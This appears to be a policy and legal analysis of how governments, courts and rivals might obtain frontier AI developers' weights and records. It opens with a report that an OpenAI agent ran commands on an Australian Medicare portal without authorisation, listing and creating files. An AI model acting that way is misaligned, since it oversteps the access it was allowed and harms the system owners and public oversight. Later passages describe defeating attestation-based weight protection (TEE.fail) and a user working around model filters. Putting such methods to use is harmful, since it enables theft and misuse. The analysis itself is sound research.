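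OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public. The email said the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

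The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, asked OpenAI's local team for more context on the model's actions, then helped schedule a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco. OpenAI had already offered to help, and no order appears to have been necessary. Services Australia checked OpenAI's account of events against its own server logs, which could show what the agent did to the portal but not what it was trying to do or what it did elsewhere.

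Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Four days later, OpenAI apologised and gave its own account of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The Australian Parliament's joint committee on AI was already holding an inquiry. Parliamentary committees in Australia can generally summon witnesses and demand documents. Either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or fine a company up to A$25,000. These powers are of little use against someone who stays in California. Australia had called on Altman to attend, but he declined and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian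 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to at least five federal and state websites, and that Kwon said it knew of no others in Australia. The company was reviewing agent activity back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

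The committee could not realistically have checked this itself. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with its own models and around 7,000 AI chips, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Just copying that much data over a 10-gigabit line would take:

50,000,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 40,000,000 seconds, or about 463 days.

A narrower demand for the full transcript of the agent that entered the Medicare portal would have been manageable. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the Australian agencies that transcript. There is also no sign that the agencies sought the model's weights, which would have done little to help them find out what happened on one morning in June.

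Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used its models to gain such access, because Anthropic does not keep some customers' data (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

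On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review and accepted them all. It withheld the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. One recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another was to consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm.

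The Australian government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers do not seem to have said whether the checks would involve API access, white-box access or something else. Legislation could follow in 2027.

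OpenAI will probably escape punishment for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, but the evidence for that claim is weak. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry only that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The parliamentary committee does not appear to have published findings on OpenAI by early December.

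On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of its internal correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman requested it. The papers show that the information security chief of Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. Parliament might have struggled to get this record of the government's dealings with OpenAI from the company itself, which is based abroad. When a developer shares sensitive documents with a foreign agency, that country's parliament may later publish them.

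Australian security agencies have proposed allowing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence" over leading systems. If a developer trained models there, at least some of its checkpoints would probably be on Australian servers, within reach of an Australian search warrant.

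## Disclosure ordered by courts for a party to a lawsuit

A competitor has no power to inspect a developer's records, but it can seek them by suing. In the United States, each party to a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence before trial, even documents that hurt its own case. This stage is called discovery. Courts in most other countries order much less disclosure. A foreign company can use discovery by suing in an American court, or by suing at home and asking an American court to collect evidence for that case.

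### American evidence for a case abroad

The second option rests on section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code. A federal district court may order someone to testify or to produce "a document or other thing" for a foreign proceeding, according to OpenJurist's *28 USC 1782*. There are three conditions:

- the person or company resides or "is found" in the court's district
- the evidence is for use in a proceeding before a foreign or international tribunal
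- the request comes from the tribunal or from an "interested person", such as a party to the case

A state-owned company can be an interested person. The court cannot override a legal privilege, such as lawyer-client confidentiality, but American law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so an applicant could easily meet the first condition there.

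The second condition excludes private arbitration. Luxshare, a Hong Kong company, wanted evidence from a Michigan car-parts maker for an arbitration in Germany. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *ZF Automotive US, Inc. v. Luxshare, Ltd* (2022), limiting "tribunal" to governmental and intergovernmental bodies. A developer therefore cannot use section 1782 for disputes that its contract sends to private arbitrators. A national court counts as a tribunal even if the same government owns the company that is suing.

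Meeting the conditions does not entitle an applicant to the evidence, because the judge has discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (2004) set out four factors for judges to weigh:

1. whether the company that holds the evidence is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign court could then order disclosure itself
2. what kind of tribunal is hearing the case, and whether it would welcome American help
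3. whether the applicant is trying to get round limits on gathering evidence, or other policies, of the foreign country or the United States
4. whether the request is unduly intrusive or burdensome

AMD had complained to the European Commission that Intel, its main competitor, was breaking competition law, and it wanted documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that AMD could apply for them although it was not formally a litigant before the Commission. The foreign case need not have begun if a ruling is reasonably in prospect, and the evidence need not be obtainable under foreign law, according to LexPlug's *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. Case Brief*. But the Commission had said it did not want the documents, and later that year the district court in California refused AMD's whole application.

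Sun notes in the UC Davis Law Review that a foreign court's attitude is only one of several factors. *Judicial Assistance as Intended* (Rubinstein 2023) proposes that judges presumptively require the foreign tribunal's consent before helping a private party. That rule would have stopped AMD's request at the start. It would do less to stop a state-owned company, whose home court might readily consent.

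The applicant can apply to the judge without the other side present. The target receives notice after the judge authorises the request and can then ask the judge to cancel it, as Fish & Richardson's *Learning from a Typical Section 1782 Discovery Case* explains. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld requests for evidence for a shareholder lawsuit in South Korea, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Upholds Section 1782 Subpoenas Concerning South Korean Suit* (2026).

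### The Hague Convention and French evidence seizures

Courts can also ask each other for evidence. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which covers civil and commercial cases, a court sends a letter of request to a central authority in the other country. In the United States, that authority is the Justice Department, which can ask a federal court to collect the evidence. As with criminal requests, the receiving country may refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security. Many member countries also refuse or restrict requests for American-style discovery of documents before trial.

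The convention gives foreign developers less protection from American courts than they might expect, because the US Supreme Court decided in 1987 that American judges do not have to use it first when seeking evidence from a foreign company that is a party to the case.

France has its own procedure for patent holders, the *saisie-contrefaçon* (infringement seizure). The holder applies to a judge without telling the other company. If the judge agrees, a bailiff enters the company's premises with technical experts, describes the suspected product or process and may take samples and documents. The holder must then sue within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer, or the seizure becomes void. An American or Chinese company with a French patent could use this procedure against a developer in Paris. The judge can have the bailiff keep trade secrets under seal until the court decides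 what the holder may see, but the material still leaves the developer's control before the developer can object.

### How American courts protect secrets

An American judge who orders disclosure of trade secrets usually restricts it with a protective order. Under the strictest terms, only the opponent's outside counsel (lawyers from an independent firm) and approved experts may see the secrets, as in the European Commission's proceedings. The court can punish anyone who breaks the order.

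American judges have trusted this arrangement even when a foreign state owns the opposing party. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese state-owned chipmaker on a US restricted export list, sued its American competitor Micron in California for patent infringement. YMTC asked for 73 printed pages of source code related to how Micron makes its memory chips, and Micron objected on national security grounds. The protective order both companies had agreed to allowed up to 1,500 printed pages, with no more than 30 in a row. The California judges ordered Micron to hand over the pages.

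The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit let stand the order requiring Micron to give YMTC source code, calling Micron's fear of a leak "conjecture" (*In re Micron Technology Inc*, 2025). YMTC had stressed that the code would go to its lawyers in the United States (Crouch, 2025). The Supreme Court then declined to step in, according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Micron's Mandamus Bid To Protect Source Code* (2025).

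The ruling is fairly narrow. Micron had asked for an exceptional remedy, so the appeals judges considered only whether the lower court had clearly abused its discretion. They did not decide whether US export controls applied to the code. The protective order made printouts subject to any such controls, and the judges expected YMTC to warn Micron before acting on a view that none applied.

OpenAI has negotiated similar protection in the copyright cases that authors brought against it in New York. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) contains these terms for inspecting source code:

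- The code is on a computer with no network connection, at the offices of OpenAI or its lawyers unless both sides agree on another place.
- Only outside counsel and up to three approved outside experts may see it, and they must give five business days' notice of an inspection.
- They leave phones, cameras and drives outside the room. They may take notes but may not copy a line of code into them.
- OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
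- The inspectors may print what they reasonably need for the case, up to 50 consecutive pages. They must keep printouts locked up and may never send them over a network.

Training data needs different arrangements because there is so much of it. In an earlier case in San Francisco, OpenAI made datasets available on an isolated computer in its own office, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) reports that the authors who were suing cancelled a search for a single book because it would have taken more than six hours. It suggests that a developer could instead supply an index of the works in a dataset, so that plaintiffs can look for their own works.

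An expert's access to confidential material under a protective order also depends on the expert's background. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, artists suing makers of image generators wanted to show confidential material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist. Zhao did not work for a competitor, but he had built tools that could disrupt the companies' products. The judge barred him from the most confidential material because he might use it inadvertently. An expert from a state laboratory that works with a state-owned developer would probably face the same objection. The judge's approach is stricter than the European Commission's test for its evaluators, which covers only ties to AI providers.

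Outside counsel can also create risks. In May 2026 a California court refused to amend its standard protective order to ban putting confidential material into AI tools, according to EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026). That case concerned video games, but in a similar case involving an AI developer, the opposing lawyers might analyse the developer's secrets with a competitor's chatbot.

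### Has a court ordered access to weights?

No public court order appears to have required a frontier developer to give its weights to an opposing party or let that party inspect them. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened, because parties often agree on inspections privately and courts seal technical filings.

The closest known order requires disclosure to an AI developer rather than by one. Disney and other studios sued the image-generation company Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Midjourney asked for records of the studios' own AI work. In June 2026 a judge in California told the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they had developed certain image and video generators, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t*). The order covers only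 tools meant to make consumer content featuring the characters in the case. "Sufficient to show" also normally lets a party choose which documents prove a point, so the studios could argue that a description of a model is enough.

Courts have ordered AI developers to produce other sensitive material. In January 2025 OpenAI had to produce a dataset used to train GPT-4, after offering only the documents of 20,000 words or more, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training* (2025). A year later a judge upheld an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs. The court had cut the number from tens of billions and required the removal of identifying details, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The dataset and logs bear directly on what OpenAI copied and what its product reproduced, whereas most copyright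 lawyers could learn nothing from a list of a trillion model weights.

In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas declined to order OpenAI to give its source code to a direct competitor. X and xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone and claimed that they needed the code to show that Apple could have included Grok as well. The judge found the code irrelevant. OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of its programming interfaces. The judge added that he would order a party to produce such sensitive material only after its opponent had tried to get the information another way. He would presumably be at least as strict about weights.

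The usual inspection room would not suit weights either. Suppose that a printed page holds 500 of a model's numbers. Micron's limit of 1,500 pages would then allow:

1,500 × 500 = 750,000 numbers.

That is less than a millionth of a one-trillion-parameter model, so the printouts would be harmless and almost useless. To run the model, an expert would need a cluster of AI chips, so the developer would have to either copy the weights onto one or give the expert access to its own servers.

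### A state-owned developer asks for weights

Suppose a state-owned developer has a patent in its home country on a training method that routes each word through only a small part of a model. It sues an American competitor in that country's courts. The competitor sells API access there but trains and runs its model in California. The state-owned developer then asks a federal court in San Francisco to order disclosure of the model's weights and all of its evaluation data.

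The application meets the three conditions because the American developer is in the district, a national court is hearing the case, and the state company is a party to it. A patent normally covers only what happens in the country that granted it, so the lawsuit may be weak if all the training took place in California. But American judges seldom decide the merits of a foreign case at this stage. If the developer had no customers in the foreign country, the judge would have more reason to suspect that the application was a speculative search for evidence.

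The judge might authorise the request before hearing from the developer, which would then ask the court to cancel or narrow it. The *Intel* factors would look roughly like this:

| Factor | For the state company | For the American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the foreign case | The home court may struggle to enforce an order in California | It is a party, so the home court can order disclosure itself |
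| Attitude of the foreign court | The home court would probably welcome the evidence, and could write to confirm this | The court may not be independent of the state that owns the plaintiff, though American judges are reluctant to rule on that |
| Evasion of limits or policies | The home country need not offer discovery of its own | Disclosure could undermine American export controls |
| Intrusion and burden | Only outside counsel and approved experts would see the material | The weights are the developer's main product, and less sensitive evidence would prove the point |

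The state company could improve its position on the first factor by suing only the developer's local subsidiary, because the American parent would then not be a party to the case in the home court. The third factor could be decisive if the developer needed a US licence to give foreigners access to the model.

The fourth factor would probably defeat the request for weights even if the others favoured the state company. The patent covers a method, and the training code shows whether the developer used it. Most of the evaluation data is also irrelevant. A test of how well the model writes malicious software does not show how it routes words, though results that compare training costs with and without the method might help to calculate damages.

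The judge could refuse everything, as happened to AMD, or cut the request down. A narrower order might cover:

- documents sufficient to show how the model routes words
- inspection of the relevant code files on an isolated computer at the office of the developer's lawyers in California
- results of any tests that measured what the method saves
- testimony from an engineer who worked on it

If the case did depend on the weights, for instance because the routing left a recognisable pattern in them, the developer's staff could run an agreed program on the model and hand over only the program's output.

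Even this material would be harder to protect than Micron's code, because the state company needs to use it in a foreign court. Its lawyers would have to file extracts there, and officials or the company's own managers might be entitled to read them. A judge in San Francisco can punish an American lawyer for a leak but has little power over a foreign official. The judge could withhold the evidence until the foreign court agrees to seal it, or release only a written summary. If neither were possible, the judge would have another reason to refuse the request.

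If the state company holds American patents, it might do better to sue in California, as YMTC did. It would only have to show that the evidence was relevant and proportionate, without satisfying the *Intel* factors, and the secrets would stay in a case that an American judge controls. But the developer could countersue, as Micron did, and demand the state company's records in return. YMTC was also challenging Micron's patents at the US Patent and Trademark Office. In November 2025 the office's director ordered YMTC to explain why those challenges should continue when it was on a federal blacklist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron Gets Help From US Patent Office in China Chips Battle* (2025).

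## Weights stored abroad or with a foreign cloud company

A government with no power over a developer may have power over someone else who holds a copy of the developer's model. Few developers own all the computers they need, so most rent them from cloud companies. The weights are then stored in data centres that another company controls, sometimes in another country.

The country where a data centre is located can search the building, seize the machines and order the operator to hand over data. A country with jurisdiction over the cloud company can order the company to produce data it holds in other countries. The table does not cover orders to the developer itself.

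| Arrangement | Who can seize the machines | Who can order the cloud company to produce data |
|---|---|---|
| French developer, its own servers in France | France | No cloud company involved |
| French developer, American company's data centre in Germany | Germany | Germany and the United States |
| American developer, American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | The UAE | The UAE and the United States |
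| American developer, Emirati company's data centre in the UAE | The UAE | The UAE, and the United States if the company does enough business there |

### American orders to cloud companies

In 2013 American investigators sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them. The Supreme Court never decided the question. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in 2018 while the case was pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. A provider must now disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*.

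Prosecutors can use the Act against foreign companies with enough business in the United States. Global Data Review (2019) explains that they can serve an order on a European provider's American subsidiary, and that the order can cover data held by the parent company if the subsidiary controls that data. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) notes that the Act does not define control. A developer that moves from an American cloud company to a European one may therefore still be exposed to such orders.

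Some European developers do put closed models on American machines. Mistral, for example, began selling one through Microsoft's cloud in 2024. Suppose that a French developer stores its weights with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, and American prosecutors want them. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains most of the steps:

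1. The prosecutors ask a judge for a warrant. They must show probable cause that the weights contain evidence of a crime. A well-founded suspicion that the developer had used a competitor's stolen secrets might be enough, but curiosity about a foreign model would not.
2. They establish that the law covers the file. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, applies to material that a customer sends to a storage or computing service, and to what the service creates by processing it. Weights that a developer uploads, or trains on rented machines, probably qualify, though no court seems to have ruled on this.
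3. They decide whom to ask. Department policy is to approach the business customer first if this is practical and would not compromise the investigation. A French company with no American office could ignore them, so they might go to the cloud company.
4. They deal with any conflict with European law. They can narrow the request, negotiate or use a mutual legal assistance treaty. If they insist on the warrant, an American court weighs the interests of both countries.

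The cloud company may warn the developer unless a judge has forbidden it. Department policy generally limits such bans to a year, but the weights could have left Frankfurt long before the developer heard about it.

The department denies using these warrants to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because courts seal many warrants. Prosecutors must also show a judge evidence of a crime, which is a better protection than the department's denial. No warrant for a frontier developer's weights appears to be public. Microsoft received 27,412 requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025 and handed over content such as emails in 5 per cent of cases, according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. Those figures mostly cover consumer accounts, so they are a poor guide to how often prosecutors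 approach a cloud company about a business customer.

American intelligence agencies have separate surveillance powers over cloud providers. Their orders are normally secret, so a foreign developer would be even less likely to learn of one.

European governments have begun to treat American control of a cloud company as a risk in itself. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which supports the Dutch digital identity system, and reaffirmed the decision in October 2026. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* notes no public evidence that American authorities had sought the system's data. In June the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of cloud sovereignty, which Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) presents as a standard American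 providers cannot meet. On 23 November Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told diplomats to counter such objections to the CLOUD Act. The Commission's proposal concerns sensitive government work, but a European developer could also choose providers that meet its standard to store its weights.

### Foreign police orders to American providers

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American providers. Without such an agreement, American law may forbid the provider to hand over a customer's messages, and the police have to request them through a treaty. Britain signed an agreement in 2019. Australia's took effect on 31 January 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Australian and US governments CLOUD Act agreement for sharing data*.

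British police might try to use the agreement to get Anthropic's weights from an American cloud company. The US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* contains several obstacles:

- The order must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison.
- It may not intentionally target a "Receiving-Party Person", which includes any corporation incorporated in the United States.
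- Police may not get round that ban by targeting someone else in order to obtain information about an American company.
- The order must identify a specific account, person, device or similar target.

The ban on targeting American companies means the agreement can't be used to obtain Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights. Even without the ban, the agreement covers only communications, data that a provider stores or processes "for a user", and related records. Police could use it to get a suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, but not weights that OpenAI keeps on its own servers for its own use.

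A provider can raise objections to an order with the British authorities and then with the American ones, who can declare that the agreement does not apply. American law does not oblige the provider to comply, so Britain would have to enforce the order under British law.

The agreement gives less protection to companies from third countries. A French developer is neither American nor British, so British police investigating a serious crime could in principle target its account with an American cloud company. They could not do so on behalf of another government, and would need American consent to share the data with another government.

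The agreement only partly protects British developers. American prosecutors cannot use it to target a company in Britain, but they can still serve an ordinary warrant on that company's American cloud provider. Article 10 of the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* expressly preserves such powers.

### Frontier models in other countries' data centres

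American developers train most of their models in the United States, but some copies already run abroad. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, including from data centres in Europe and Asia. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies a model into accounts in each region, and the model's developer cannot access those accounts. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon's security and on its contract with Amazon to protect those copies.

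In May 2025, OpenAI announced a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 and the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the project's partners, and sets a goal of ten such partnerships around the world. The first shipments of Nvidia chips for the UAE had arrived by May 2026, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). It is unclear how much of the cluster was running by early December.

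The Decoder reports that G42 pays for the cluster, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42 is also a state-linked AI developer. It has built language models, including one for Arabic, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. One of its companies, Khazna, builds the group's data centres.

OpenAI says no person or company will have access to its models without its direct approval. In its security policy for these partnerships, OpenAI also promises a risk review before each deployment and acknowledges that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of G42's cloud business Core42, says an agreement between the two governments led to a "regulated technology environment". This environment has physical protections against chip diversion and controls on access to the systems.

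OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will store its newest weights in Abu Dhabi, where it will keep the encryption keys or whose staff will handle the machines, all of which would matter in a seizure. It also has not explained what it would do if the UAE ordered its partners to let officials in.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that G42 was also working with OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, with training in the local dialect and possibly content restrictions. This does not show that G42 received any weights, because it could supply examples and opinions while OpenAI trained the model on its own machines.

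The UAE would lose a lot by seizing an American model. G42's licence-free access to advanced American chips ends in April 2027 unless Washington renews it or the company becomes American, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and those shares would probably lose value if a model leaked. These incentives are strong while relations are good, but they could weaken if the United States cut off the chips first.

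War is another risk. Attackers hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A developer with copies elsewhere would not lose its model this way, but it might have to evacuate the staff who guard the machines.

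### A host that is already inside the building

Much of the discussion of weight security starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
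|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues list bribery, extortion and physical break-ins among the possible attacks, as well as remote hacking. But a host government, unlike most attackers, can order the guards to let it in, then spend months examining the machines in a laboratory. A data centre could be very well defended against foreign spies and still be vulnerable to the local police. A developer that aims for SL4 at home would have to assess separately which of its defences would still work if the host government forced the operator to cooperate.

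Later work has dealt more directly with operators that a developer does not trust. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described how a developer could keep weights encrypted on a cloud company's machines and decrypt them only inside a protected environment. The main steps in such a design are:

1. The developer stores an encrypted copy of the weights in the data centre and keeps the key elsewhere.
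2. A processor there starts the model software in an isolated area of memory, which it encrypts.
3. The processor signs a statement of what software it is running, known as an attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the statement and releases the key only if the hardware and software are ones it has approved.
5. The weights are decrypted inside the protected area, where the operator's ordinary software cannot read them.

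Keeping the encryption key in another country protects stored copies well against seizure. Officials who seize a disk cannot read the file on it, and a cloud company without the key can hand over only the encrypted file. The US Department of Justice says that the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, but a provider that has a key may have to hand it over under other laws.

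A running model is harder to protect because the machine needs the weights in usable form. Withholding the key after an alarm stops new machines from starting, but those already running continue until someone erases their memory or cuts the power. Skilled officials would leave an ordinary server on, because its memory is lost within seconds or minutes of being unplugged.

Hardware encryption is meant to protect the weights, but physical access can defeat it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented an attack called TEE.fail. By placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, they recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. They also showed how an attacker could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A host with an attestation key could make a machine it controls look like an approved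 one, and the developer's server would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to stop.

Encrypted hardware is a good defence against a curious employee of the cloud company, or against police who have a warrant but no laboratory for attacking the hardware. It would probably only delay a host state that badly wants the model. Developers can strengthen the protection by accepting attestations only from individual machines they have registered, and by watching for machines that go offline or move.

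### What contracts and laws add

A hosting contract can require the operator to report government orders, and can let the developer inspect the site, leave, and have its copies deleted. These terms are useful while relations are good, but the host state's law overrides a private contract, and an official order may forbid the operator to tell anyone about it. If the operator breaks the contract, the developer can sue for damages, but that does not recover the weights. The most useful term lets the developer erase the machines remotely without the operator's help.

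Governments can promise each other stronger protection for data stored abroad. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval, an arrangement often called a data embassy. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state had one by October 2026, but Core42 plans a network of data centres under similar agreements, according to Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026).

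Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to companies. It has three types of hub:

- a private hub, which a foreign government uses for itself
- an extended hub, which an operator runs under a foreign government's law
- a virtual hub, in which a provider stores customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia has approved

An American developer would probably use a virtual hub, since the other two types require its government to make an agreement. American courts could then order the disclosure of the weights, and Saudi courts would help enforce the orders. The developer would have legal grounds to refuse a Saudi official who asked for the weights, but this would not stop the official from entering a building on Saudi soil, and Saudi Arabia could change the law or end the arrangement. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy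 on the region, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or member-state law. A provider may obey a foreign court order based on a treaty. Without a treaty, it may obey only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate, lets the provider object before a court, and allows that court to consider the interests that European law protects.

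For the French developer with weights in Frankfurt, Article 32 gives the American cloud company a reason to challenge the warrant, which the American court can weigh. It also requires the company to hand over only the minimum. But an American warrant may well meet the article's conditions, since American judges require specific orders and can consider foreign law. The company must normally tell the customer about the request before complying, but may delay doing so to protect a criminal investigation. If the weights count as personal data, which is disputed, Article 48 of the GDPR restricts foreign orders instead, as Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* describes.

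Article 32 does not cover copies stored outside the EU, and it does not restrict requests from European governments. American courts do not have to follow it, so a cloud company that receives an American order could face penalties in the US for refusing or in the EU for complying. The developer would be better protected if it held the encryption key, because the provider could then disclose only encrypted data.

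### Pressure on local staff

Officials who cannot break the encryption may pressure people instead. The Washington Post reported that in 2021 Russian agents threatened Google's top executive in Moscow with prison unless the company removed an opposition voting app within 24 hours. Google removed the app, although its engineers in California were out of Russia's reach.

A developer can reduce the value of such threats by ensuring that nobody in the host country can release a key or copy the weights alone. It can require two people outside that country to approve any unusual transfer, and give local technicians access only to hardware. The technicians remain a risk because they have to replace broken chips and could attach a device while doing so.

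These rules do not guarantee the staff's safety. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not provided messages in a drugs case. WhatsApp said it did not have them. A judge ordered his release the next day, but a less independent court might have kept him in prison until the company gave in. Developers therefore need to decide in advance whether they would surrender weights to free an employee, and may prefer not to send anyone who could become a target.

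The surest protection is to keep the weights at home and serve foreign customers over the internet. Distance costs little time for most uses. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip over a 15,000-kilometre cable takes:

30,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.15 seconds.

Developers go abroad mainly for electricity, money and customers who want their data to stay in their own country. Speed is a weaker reason, because a user who waits several seconds for an answer would barely notice the extra delay from a distant data center. Developers could still run older or smaller models abroad and keep the newest weights at home, which OpenAI's policy of reviewing each deployment would allow.

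## What a rival could do with the material

A competitor that obtained a developer's material could catch up faster, and other people could use the same material to cause harm. Some material poses mainly one of these dangers. A cheaper way to train models would let a competitor narrow the developer's lead without hurting anyone else. A set of test questions about pathogens, with the correct answers, would do little for a competitor's sales but could help someone make a weapon.

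### Weights

A rival that receives weights gets a finished product, but the training cost it saves may be much less than what the developer spent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It labels that figure speculative. For Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January, its estimate is 5.8 × 10^24:

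6.6 × 10^25 ÷ 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 11.

On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot therefore came close to GPT-5 within six months of its release, using about an eleventh of the computing. A rival that received GPT-5's weights in January 2026 would have saved roughly the cost of Kimi K2.5. The weights would have been worth much more in August 2025. These figures leave out failed experiments, data and salaries, and Moonshot may have had help from American models, as their developers allege.

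A copy of the weights also frees its holder from the developer's supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude in risky work on bird flu. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Nobody could enforce those filters on someone who held the strongest model's weights.

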